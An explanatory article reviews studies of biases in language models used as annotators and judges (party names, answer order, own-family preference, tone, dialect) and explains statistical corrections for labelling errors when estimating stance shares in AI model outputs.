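*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* used 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models labelled each statement as positive, negative or neutral toward immigration. Each statement appeared once without a party name and once with each of four parties' names inserted after "We". Each model repeated the task ten times.

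The models' labels were mostly consistent across the ten runs, with Krippendorff's alpha averaging 0.78 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and close to 1 for the Llama models. But inserting the name of the left-wing Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and inserting the name of the far-right Freedom Party made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. The rest of the wording was identical, so these differences came from the party names, and averaging more runs would not have removed them.

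A reader who knows a party's record can reasonably use it to interpret a vague statement. But if a researcher uses the labels to compare parties, some of the measured difference will come from the parties' reputations rather than from what they wrote. In the original experiment, human annotators also responded to the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party. The paper concludes that models respond more strongly than people, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical method. With a different method, the Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by 45.6 points.

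### An evaluation of 21 judges

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine developers in March and April 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The judges read two answers to a question and chose the better one, so the results concern judgments of quality, not stance. The researchers used three benchmarks. MT-Bench records which answer human experts preferred, JudgeBench records which answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one.

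The researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for the first answer was from one half. Some of the steadiest judges were strongly affected by the order:

| Judge | Agreement with itself | Position bias | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
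| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.51 | 0.84 |

Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical answers on every run but favoured answers in one position over the other by about 69 to 31. Newer and larger models generally had less position bias, though GPT-5.4 still had a bias of 0.083. A stance judge usually reads one text at a time, so it has no answer order to be biased by, but the order of the labels in the prompt could have a similar effect.

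On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human choice 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which is too small to explain it. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one third, and a judge that matched 84.9% of the labels would have a kappa of about 0.77, not the 0.51 reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The percentages leave out comparisons that people called a tie. If the kappas include them, much of the gap would come from the judges' difficulty with ties.

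Rankings also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B was 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The MT-Bench scores were so close that small differences could move a judge several places, but Llama's kappa also fell from 0.47 to 0.28. A judge's place on a general leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of how well it will label stance, which none of the three benchmarks tests. The researchers switched off reasoning in models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may have lowered their scores.

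### Reliance on sentiment

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, measured how much GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B relied on a text's emotional tone. They divided texts into positive, neutral and negative groups, then calculated the models' recall for each stance label in each group. A model misled by tone will find most of the opposing texts in the negative group but miss many of the supporting texts there.

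For each group, they took the standard deviation of the recalls:

spread = √[ (1/K) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² ]

Here K is the number of stance labels, rᵢ is the recall for label i, and r̄ is the average recall. The bias score is the average spread across the three groups. With invented figures, it works like this:

| Tone of the texts | Recall, support | Recall, oppose | Recall, neutral | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
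| Positive | 90% | 30% | 60% | 24.5 |
| Neutral | 60% | 70% | 50% | 8.2 |
| Negative | 30% | 90% | 60% | 24.5 |

The bias score here is about 19, but a judge can get a high score without relying on tone at all. A judge that found 90% of supporting texts, 90% of opposing texts and only 30% of neutral ones in every group would score 28. There is better evidence that tone matters in a separate comparison of each group's recalls with the model's overall recalls, where the models labelled too many positive texts as supporting and too many negative texts as opposing.

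The researchers tried to reduce the bias by warning the models that sentiment was a misleading cue, and separately by giving them four worked examples with reasoning. The results on the SemEval tweets were mixed:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5, bias | GPT-3.5, macro F1 | LLaMA-2, bias | LLaMA-2, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.1 | 52.8 | 17.8 | 60.1 |
| With a warning | 23.8 | 51.8 | 19.2 | 63.6 |
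| With worked examples | 18.1 | 67.6 | 27.5 | 58.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that prompting didn't solve the problem, although the worked examples clearly helped GPT-3.5.

Their own solution was to train a small encoder to correct the language model's labels. The encoder takes the text, the target, and the model's label and explanation, and outputs a new label. Its training data included altered copies of the labelled texts. Some copies had a different tone but the same stance, and others had small changes that reversed the stance. This made tone a less useful cue to stance.

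On the five main SemEval targets, the encoder raised GPT-3.5's average from 73.3 to 76.2 and lowered its bias score from 18.1 to 11.3. LLaMA-2's average rose from 68.0 to 73.8, and its bias score fell from 27.5 to 9.6. On the VAST dataset, GPT-3.5's macro F1 rose from 70.1 to 80.0.

For targets absent from the training data, the correction helped only when the encoder was also trained on the altered copies. On unseen SemEval targets, GPT-3.5 averaged 71.5 without correction, 61.4 with an encoder trained only on the original texts, and 72.5 with the full method. The method needs labelled stance data, so part of the improvement may come from ordinary training on the task rather than from removing a bias. Both language models are now several generations old, and there appears to be no similar measurement for a 2026 model.

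### Dialect and reading difficulty

A judge might also associate a way of writing with a political position. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and four small open models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and FLAN-T5-large. The stance datasets didn't record the writer's dialect or the text's difficulty, so the researchers used software to label both.

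To identify dialect, the researchers used an existing program that estimates the probability that a text is in each of four forms of English, and they assigned each text the most probable form. The program tagged 339 of the 20,914 political tweets in P-Stance as African American English. The researchers compared how the models labeled these tweets with how the models labeled equally large samples of tweets tagged as standard American English.

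For reading difficulty, they used the Flesch formula:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Texts scoring 80 or more counted as easy and those scoring below 30 as very difficult, with two groups in between. The texts were posts from a debate website and tweets about Trump and Biden.

The main measure of bias was a difference in recall. If a model correctly identifies 80% of the opposing posts in one group and 70% in another, the difference is 0.10. Averaged over politicians and stances, ignoring the direction, the differences were:

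| Attribute | Mistral | Llama | Falcon | FLAN | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Reading difficulty | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The paper's abstract says that language models associate African American dialect with opposition to Donald Trump, but the results describe "very little bias" based on dialect and report this association only for FLAN, where it was small.

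Even these small averages may be mostly noise. If the 339 tweets are spread evenly over three politicians and two stances, each comparison uses about 57. At 80% recall, sampling error alone would produce an average difference of about 0.04, because differences in both directions count as positive. That is as large as GPT-3.5's difference and about half the size of the others.

Reading difficulty sometimes had much larger effects. On marijuana, Mistral was up to 40 points less likely to recognise opposition in easy posts than in other posts. Simple language may not have caused these errors, because easy posts may also state their position less clearly or rely more on sarcasm. The party-name experiment avoids this problem because it changes only the name.

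Errors in the automatic tags make the results harder to interpret. The paper gives no error rate for the dialect program on these tweets. If the program tagged 1% of the standard English tweets as African American English, about 200 of the 339 tweets in that group would be there by mistake. Such errors would usually make a real bias look smaller, because the two groups would be more alike. They could also make a bias appear where there is none if the program was responding to hurried typing. The paper's example of a tweet tagged as African American English has little punctuation and spells "what" as "wat", which is common in many people's tweets.

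The Flesch formula is also unreliable for short posts. A 20-word sentence with 30 syllables scores 59.6, which counts as difficult. Splitting it into two ten-word sentences raises the score to 69.8, which counts as medium, even though the words are the same.

### The judge's own politics

Judges with the same political lean can agree closely and all be wrong in the same direction. For *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) chose three judges whose own answers to political questions differed. Grok-4.1 was furthest right, GPT-4.1-mini was furthest left, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in between. The judges rated how strongly AI models' responses expressed ten political traits, and a formula combined the ratings into a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The judges agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91.

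The judges also scored three control responses, giving averages of 50.1 to the left-leaning one, −62.3 to the right-leaning one, and 15.5 to the balanced one. Their scores for the balanced response were very close together, so averaging them didn't remove the offset from zero. This offset may reflect the judges' politics, but the formula could also favour traits that balanced writing tends to express, or the balanced response may not have been quite neutral.

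Some researchers try to avoid the problem by measuring only changes in a model's stance. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) assumes that a judge's bias stays about the same across conditions and therefore cancels out. That assumption would fail if the conditions changed the responses in ways that affect the judge's bias, for example by leading the model to mention the user's party.

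In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) checked their judge more thoroughly. They gave seven open models descriptions of international crimes, then swapped the aggressor and the victim. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the two responses and rated from 0 to 15 how unequally they treated the countries. It also named the country they treated better.

The researchers then had this judge and a second one, GLM-4.7, score 1,050 pairs of responses with the countries hidden. They called the countries "Country X" and "Country Y" and removed or replaced other identifying details, such as capitals and leaders' names. When they hid only the countries' names, GLM-4.7 could still identify both countries in about 45% of the pairs from active conflicts. Masking the other details as well reduced this to 10%.

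Hiding the countries' identities lowered Claude's average score by 0.25 points for countries in conflict or political tension and by 0.05 points for fictional countries, which had no real identity to hide. Knowing the countries' identities therefore added only about 0.20 points on the 15-point scale.

Masking had a larger effect on which country the judge considered favoured. The results moved closer to an even split for 11 of 24 countries. Claude judged that the responses favoured Israel in 78% of the relevant pairs with the names visible and 50% with them hidden. For the United States, the share fell from 79% to 54%. Abboud and colleagues point out that the judge could have been biased or could have used relevant knowledge that masking removed. This result is more worrying for stance measurement than the small change in scores, because a stance label is a judgment about direction.

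GLM-4.7 scored the original pairs 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude did, but ranked the seven models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.93). Two judges can therefore produce nearly the same ranking but disagree about how large the problem is.

Finally, two people rated 50 pairs without seeing the judges' ratings. Half were random pairs, and half were pairs on which the two judges disagreed most. Weighted kappa, which treats large disagreements as worse than small ones, was:

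| Raters | All 50 pairs | Random half |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Claude and the people | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.7 and the people | 0.33 | 0.66 |

The random half is the better guide to ordinary performance, but 25 pairs are too few for a precise estimate. Claude's agreement with the people on that half was 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.81. On the disputed half, it was only 0.24, while the people agreed with each other at 0.67, which suggests that these pairs were much harder for the judges than for the people.

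### Kinship between the judge and the tested model

Pipelines often use a judge from the same developer as one of the models they score. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured how this affects judgments of quality. They had models from four open families compare answers from all four, with no model judging its own answers.

Comparing how a judge treats its own family with how it treats the others would be misleading, because some families simply write better answers. The researchers instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. The figures are the average share of support the answers received against their rivals, with differences calculated before rounding:

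| Family of the answers | From the same family's judge | From the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

The Yi judge's bias toward its own family appeared only in comparison with the other judges, because it gave its own family no more support than it gave the others. Controlling for human judgments of quality didn't reduce judges' preference for their own families. Much of this preference seems to be related to familiarity. The words in their own family's answers were about twice as predictable to judges, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

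*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models judging medical answers ranked their own higher than outside judges did, and that hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of this bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found the same bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in two older Claude models, and the opposite in Llama 3 8B.

In these studies, judges decided which answer was better, and no study appears to have tested whether a judge labels stance differently when a related model wrote the text. The effect may be smaller for stance, since a judge that prefers familiar writing has no obvious reason to call it supportive. But it might recognise a related model's cautious phrasing as mild support where another judge would label it neutral.

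A pipeline owner can test for bias toward related models by having several judges label answers from several models. Suppose a judge labels 70% of a related model's answers as supporting a value, while the other judges label 62% of them that way. The eight-point difference could be bias toward the related model, or the judge may use the "support" label more often in general. If the judge also labels 58% of unrelated models' answers as supporting the value, compared with 50% for the other judges, the difference is again eight points, so there is no sign of bias toward the related model.

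### Finding the labels most likely to be wrong

Since people can't check every label, a pipeline owner has to decide which ones to review. Sabbaghan and Caragea (2026), in *B-CARE*, use a second language model to rank labels by how likely they are to be wrong. This model sees the text and the target but not the first model's label. It rates the evidence for each possible stance from 0 (none) to 3 (strong and direct), and the risk score is

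risk = strongest evidence for another label − evidence for the chosen label

If a judge labels a text "oppose" and the second model rates the evidence as 3 for support, 1 for oppose and 0 for neutral, the risk is 2. A score of −3 means strong evidence for the chosen label and none for any other.

The researchers tested the method on 5,206 texts from four stance datasets, using labels from Phi-4, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 3 27B. On average, the 20% of labels ranked riskiest contained 41.1% of the errors, about twice the share expected in a random 20%. The method hides the original label from the second model, and revealing it made the ranking worse in all 12 combinations of dataset and model.

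A simpler approach, using the original models' confidence in their labels, did nearly as well. The 20% of labels with the lowest confidence contained 37.5% of the errors. B-CARE was clearly better at separating right labels from wrong ones in four combinations, clearly worse in four, and not clearly different in the other four. B-CARE is more practical for closed models, many of which don't give users the probabilities needed to calculate confidence.

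B-CARE could help direct human review, though Sabbaghan and Caragea didn't test it with real reviewers. Suppose 250 of 1,000 labels are wrong and reviewers can check 200. At the average rate in the study, they would see about 103 of the errors, compared with 50 in a random sample. If they corrected every error they saw, the error rate would fall from 25% to about 15%, instead of 20% with random checking.

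Errors could still remain where the two models share a bias. If both mistake the same sarcastic comments for sincere praise, the second model will find strong evidence for the wrong label, and those comments will go to the bottom of the review list. Owners should also check a random sample of labels, including ones the models agree on.

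## How labelling errors change an overall score

Most pipelines report a share, such as the percentage of a model's answers that support free criticism of the government. *Stance Quantification* (2021) treats estimating such shares as a separate problem from labelling single texts. The error in a share depends both on how many mistakes the judge makes and on whether the answers it wrongly counts as support are offset by the supportive answers it misses.

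### From the true share to the observed share

Let p be the true share of supporting texts. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of supporting texts that the judge labels "support", which is the same as its recall for that class. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all other texts that it wrongly labels "support". The observed share, q, includes texts of both kinds:

q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

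Suppose the judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.85 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.20. If 300 of 1,000 texts support the value, the judge correctly identifies 255 of them and wrongly counts 140 of the other 700, so the observed share is 39.5%. If 600 texts support it, the judge correctly identifies 510 and wrongly counts 80 of the other 400, so the observed share is 59%. The observed difference between the two cases is therefore 19.5 points, although the real difference is 30.

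Rearranging the equation as q = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p shows why. The judge multiplies any difference in the true share by TPR − FPR, which is 0.65 here. Its mistakes cancel out only when the true share is FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), or about 57% in this example. It reports too much support when the true share is below that point and too little when it is above. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) explains that the error grows in proportion to the distance from this point. An owner who tests the judge on texts with 60% support will find the total almost correct, but on texts with 30% support the total will be 9.5 points too high.

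Labelling more texts doesn't remove the error caused by wrong labels, because it reduces only the error from chance in which texts were sampled. With a true share of 30%, the usual 95% interval around the observed share would run from about 36.5% to 42.5% for 1,000 texts, and from 39.2% to 39.8% for 100,000. Both intervals miss the true share, and the narrower one makes the wrong estimate look more certain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30. Except at a few values of the true share, the intervals from the judge's raw labels almost never contained it.

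### How unequal errors create a false gap

Labelling errors can make two AI models seem to differ when they don't. Suppose both models support a value in 40% of their answers, and the judge has a TPR of 0.85 for both. Its FPR, however, is 0.10 for the first model and 0.25 for the second, for one of the reasons discussed under judge bias. The first model then scores 0.34 + 0.06, or 40%, and the second scores 0.34 + 0.15, or 49%. With 1,000 answers from each model, the gap is about four times its standard error, so it would pass an ordinary significance test.

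High accuracy offers little protection. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a study of whether a new drug causes more allergic reactions, with three imaginary annotators reading 10,000 patients' notes. The true effect was 1.0 on the scale that logistic regression uses:

| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more reactions among patients on the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
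| Misses more reactions among the other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

In one simulation, the least accurate annotator produced the estimate closest to the true value. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports another simulation in which the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true effect only 40% of the time.

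### Three labels and abstention

With three labels, each observed share combines texts from all three true classes. The arithmetic for a net score (support minus opposition) is simple if the judge makes mistakes equally often on both sides. Let S be the true net score, *a* the share of texts with a stance that the judge labels "neutral", and *r* the share that it reverses. Let N be the true share of neutral texts, and let f₁ and f₂ be the shares of those texts that it labels "support" and "oppose". Then

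observed net score = S(1 − a − 2r) + N(f₁ − f₂)

Abstention moves the net score toward zero. If 50% of texts support a value and 20% oppose it, the true net score is +30 points. A judge that abstains on a quarter of the texts on each side will label 37.5% as supporting and 15% as opposing, for a net score of +22.5 points. The ratio of support to opposition stays the same, so a score calculated only from texts labelled with a stance would still be correct.

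Unequal abstention can push the score the other way. In the same collection, a judge that abstained on half of the opposing texts but only a tenth of the supporting ones would label 45% of the texts as supporting and 10% as opposing, and the score would rise to +35.

Errors on neutral texts distort the score most when neutral texts are common. Suppose 25% of texts support a value, 15% oppose it and 60% are neutral, so the true score is +10. The judge abstains on 20% of texts with a stance and reverses 5%, which shrinks their contribution to +7. If it also labels 10% of neutral texts "support" and 4% "oppose", it adds 3.6 points, and the measured score is +10.6. If the support and opposition percentages are swapped, the true score is −10 but the measured score is −3.4. Someone who checked only the first collection would think the judge was nearly perfect, because its errors almost cancel there.

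### Inverting the error rates

An owner who knows the judge's error rates can solve the first equation for the true share:

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

An observed share of 39.5% becomes (0.395 − 0.20) / 0.65, or 30%. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Quantification* (2019) calls it "adjusted classify and count". With three labels, the correction requires inverting the full table of error rates. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) warns that the resulting shares can fall below 0 or above 1.

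The method assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the texts people have labelled as on the texts being scored. If so, an owner can reuse old labelled texts for a new collection, even if the share of supporting texts differs between the two.

Reusing error rates across AI models is riskier. In the two-model example, correcting each model's share with its own error rates gives 40% for both. An owner who pooled the models' answers would instead estimate a single false positive rate of about 0.175 and get corrected shares of 33.3% and 46.7%, which widens the false gap from 9 points to more than 13.

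Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. Two judges marked answers to test questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as correct or incorrect. On biology questions, TPR − FPR for the judge Mistral Large was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. On maths questions the figures were 0.52 and 0.40. In the biology test, one comparison that used shared error rates gave a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive. Fiedler recommends measuring TPR − FPR separately for each model before using the same correction for them. Error rates may vary less across models when judging stance rather than correctness, but an owner would need to check this.

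Even separate error rates for each group may not be enough to correct an estimate of a finer pattern. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of how language models label online conversations, found that the models tended to label comments as escalation when they addressed someone as "you". Correcting for the measured error rates didn't fix the resulting patterns.

The estimate also becomes unstable when TPR − FPR is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies errors in the estimated rates. Too few human labels can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used only three labels to estimate how well a judge recognised one class, and three of the four corrected shares were negative.

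### Adding the average human–machine difference

Another approach measures the total error directly. People label a random sample of the collection, and the owner adds the average difference between their labels and the judge's (human minus judge) to the judge's overall share. This method, developed by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gives valid confidence intervals without assumptions about how the judge works.

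Suppose a judge labels 39.5% of 10,000 answers "support", and the true share is 30%. The owner draws 400 answers at random. People label 132 of them "support" (33.0%). The judge labels 166 of them "support" (41.5%), because it misses 20 of those 132 and wrongly adds 54 others. The human share is 8.5 points lower than the judge's, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 39.5 − 8.5, or 31.0%.

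The sample happened to contain too much support. The judge's labels help to reveal this, because the judge also found more support in the sample than in the whole collection. But a poor judge can add more noise than information. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the judge's labels a weight, λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible:

estimate = human share in sample + λ × (judge's share overall − judge's share in sample)

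A λ of 0 uses only the human labels, and a λ of 1 gives the plain correction. Here the best value is about 0.57, and the estimate is 33.0 − 0.57 × 2.0, or 31.9%. The same 400 labels would give these results under each method:

| Method | Estimated support | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 39.5% | 38.5% to 40.5% |
| Human labels only | 33.0% | 28.4% to 37.6% |
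| Inverted error rates | 29.9% | 23.8% to 36.0% |
| Human–machine difference added | 31.0% | 26.8% to 35.2% |
| Same, with λ = 0.57 | 31.9% | 28.2% to 35.6% |

Only the uncorrected interval misses the true share. Inversion came closest to that share by luck, and its interval is wider than the one from human labels alone. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between AI answers, Lee and colleagues also found that none of their seven judges was accurate enough for inversion to beat human labels alone. By their formula, a judge equally accurate on both classes must be more than about 85% accurate for inversion to have any advantage. In the example above, weighting the judge's labels makes 400 human labels about as informative as 630 would be alone.

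Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues introduced, replaces each label with a corrected value:

corrected value = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here g is the predicted label, 1 for "support" and 0 for anything else, which in the simplest version is the judge's own label. Y is the human label, R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the text was chosen for human labelling. In the example, π is 400/10,000, or 0.04. A supporting text the judge missed gets a value of 0 + 25 = 25, and a text it wrongly called supporting gets 1 − 25 = −24. These values make no sense as labels for single texts, but their average is 31.0%, the same as before.

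Writing the correction this way allows π to vary between texts. An owner worried about missed opposition could have people check one in five texts labelled "neutral" and one in fifty of the rest. The corrected values can also replace the labels in a regression, for example one that compares several AI models. The method requires the owner to know every text's probability of selection, and none can be zero. Checking only the labels most likely to be wrong violates this condition, because the remaining texts have no chance of selection. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated samples in which a text's chance of receiving a human label depended on what that label would be. Tests comparing independent groups in these samples found too many false differences, even after correction.

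Both methods also assume that the labelled sample comes from the collection being scored. In the first example, the human share exceeded the judge's by one point when true support was 60%. Adding that point to the judge's score for a collection with 30% true support would raise the estimate from 39.5% to 40.5%, slightly further from the true value. Inversion would correct this score if the error rates stayed the same. All three corrections can only bring the score closer to what the human labels would have given, so they don't remove mistakes that the annotators share with the judge.

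### How often conclusions change

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often replacing human labels with a language model's would change a researcher's conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including stance detection, with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. A conclusion counted as wrong if it differed from the one drawn from human labels on whether a difference was statistically significant, or on its direction.

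| Error | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Found a difference where the human labels showed none | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Missed a difference that the human labels showed | 31.7% | 59.1% |
| Found a difference in the opposite direction | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Overall risk | 31.2% | 50.3% |

The overall risk is the average of the error rate for hypotheses without a real difference (the first row) and the error rate for hypotheses with one (the next two rows added together). Assigning labels at random would give a risk of 52.6%, so the smallest Llama model was hardly better than chance by this measure.

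Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. They were most common near the threshold for significance, where two nearly identical estimates count as opposite conclusions if they fall on different sides of it. But errors also occurred when the evidence for a difference was strong. High accuracy reduced the risk of these errors but did not eliminate it, and one task with a weighted F1 of 93% still had a risk of 50%.

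A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one combination showed a statistically significant difference. For 68.3% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. Baumann and colleagues call this "LLM hacking", by analogy with trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. They recommend choosing the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them.

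Rewording a prompt can change the results substantially even if the meaning stays the same. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a prompt with rearranged clauses gave results 8 to 28 percentage points away from those of the other wordings. Replacing words with synonyms changed the result by only 3 points, which could have been chance.

Yang and Wang found similar problems when they relabelled the data from two published studies with eight models. In a trial of a reading programme, scores from all eight models showed that the programme improved pupils' essays, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from human scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones didn't give the estimate closest to 0.44. In a study of Russian state television, human labels had shown that broadcasts mentioned officials more often in connection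 with good economic news than bad. Labels from two of the eight models reversed this result. According to notes on Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu (2025), a larger test with 15 models and 14 political science studies, changing the model altered the original conclusion 37% of the time.

The models in Baumann and colleagues' study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three doctoral students and 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, label texts from 14 political science studies. On the seven more reliable tasks, agreement among the students averaged 0.61 (Krippendorff's alpha). Excluding the oldest model, agreement between the students and the models ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. The models also agreed less with a student on texts that the other two students labelled differently.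 Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and instructions, so a different label isn't necessarily a mistake.

Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between human agreement and the risk of a wrong conclusion. But they had removed the texts on which annotators disagreed, which left little variation in agreement to study. Nakamura and colleagues' result is also inconclusive, because two judges can agree with people equally often and still make mistakes that favour different groups.

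Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when some texts remain ambiguous. If 350 of 1,000 texts clearly support a value, 550 clearly don't, and 100 are ambiguous, the share that supports it lies between 35% and 45%. A five-point difference between two such collections wouldn't show which one contains more support.

### What a validation sample can prove

If a judge labels 85 of 100 validation texts correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 77% to 91%. Estimates for rare classes are much less precise. If only ten of the texts oppose the value and the judge finds eight of them, the 95% interval for its recall on opposing texts runs from about 49% to 94%.

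*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives an example with 250 randomly chosen job advertisements. The feature of interest appears in 13% of them, and the language model misses it in 55% of those. The sample therefore contains only about 18 misses, and the precision of the correction depends on them. If the researcher is comparing ten groups, each group has fewer than two misses on average.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that a rare label also requires checking many texts that it doesn't fit. Suppose a judge assesses 100 texts that don't oppose the value and labels none of them "oppose". Its actual false positive rate could still be about 3%. If only 2% of the texts in the collection oppose the value, that rate would produce more false "oppose" labels than there are opposing texts.

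Showing that a judge makes errors at the same rate for two AI models takes even more labels. If both models support a value in 40% of their answers, an FPR of 0.10 for one and 0.15 for the other creates a false gap of three points. An owner needs about 680 non-supporting answers from each model, or more than 1,100 randomly chosen answers from each, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in FPR. With 100 answers from each, the owner would probably find no significant difference in error rates and might wrongly conclude that the three-point gap was real.

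In Lee and colleagues' tests on Chatbot Arena, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. They also give an example where about 200 human labels narrow the interval to less than 10 points, but it is a poor guide for planning because the observed share and the judge's FPR are both 0.30. This makes the corrected share zero, and cutting off the impossible negative values shortens the interval.

The benefit of the corrections also depends on the number of human labels. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, the rate of false differences was about 10% with 100 human labels alone and 30% to 38% with uncorrected machine labels, with or without some human ones. Design-based supervised learning and a similar method also reduced false differences, but they missed real ones up to 60 percentage points more often than uncorrected labels did. On average, 1,000 human labels alone gave a lower overall risk than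 any method that used a language model. Yang (2025) suggests that design-based supervised learning needs 600 to 1,000 or more human labels to be worthwhile.

These results are less favourable than the theory behind *PPI++*, in which well-chosen weights essentially never make an estimate less precise than one based on human labels alone. This may be because the theory applies to large samples, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the best weight. An owner can use a pilot sample to estimate how well the judge's labels predict human ones, then calculate how many more labels the comparison needs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for doing so.

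## Pipelines that score models and their training data

Researchers who score an AI model's values or political positions usually choose topics or value propositions, collect text about each one, have a judge label the stance of every text, and average the labels. They collect the text by prompting the model or, when scoring a training collection, by searching it for relevant passages. A mistake at any step affects the average, but most published checks concern the labels.

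For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) started with 1.77 million prompts that people had sent to chatbots. From these they took 212 political issues, such as "AI regulation", and 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about". Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative wording ("capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad"), so combining every wording with every template gives 2.49 million prompts. For their experiments they used 1,000 of the templates and collected five answers to each prompt from each of eight models. One judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled all 25.4 million answers.

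The judge chose among six labels: "only pro", "mostly pro", "neutral or ambivalent", "mostly con", "only con" and "refusal". "Mostly" means an answer overwhelmingly takes one side but briefly mentions the other.

### Choosing and testing the judge

To choose a judge, two researchers labelled 500 answers from a pilot study. They disagreed on 14 (2.8%), and a third researcher settled those. The team then tried 13 models with eight prompts each on the same 500 answers. The best combination, Llama 3.1 70B with its fifth prompt, had a macro F1 of 0.77. Most of its errors were mix-ups between the labels "only" and "mostly", and merging the two raised the score to 0.88.

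The same 500 answers were therefore used both to choose the best of 104 combinations and to score it. Some combinations will do well on these answers by luck, and choosing the highest score favours the lucky ones. The 0.77 is probably too high, but perhaps by only 0.01 or 0.02, because four of Llama's eight prompts scored 0.76 or 0.77 and Qwen 2.5 72B also reached 0.76. Choosing the judge on half of the answers and scoring it on the other half would have avoided the problem. Prompt wording made a much larger difference, since Llama's worst prompt scored 0.62.

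The low rate of human disagreement suggests that ambiguous answers don't explain most of the judge's errors. However, both annotators co-wrote the study, and people who had not helped design the labels might have disagreed more often.

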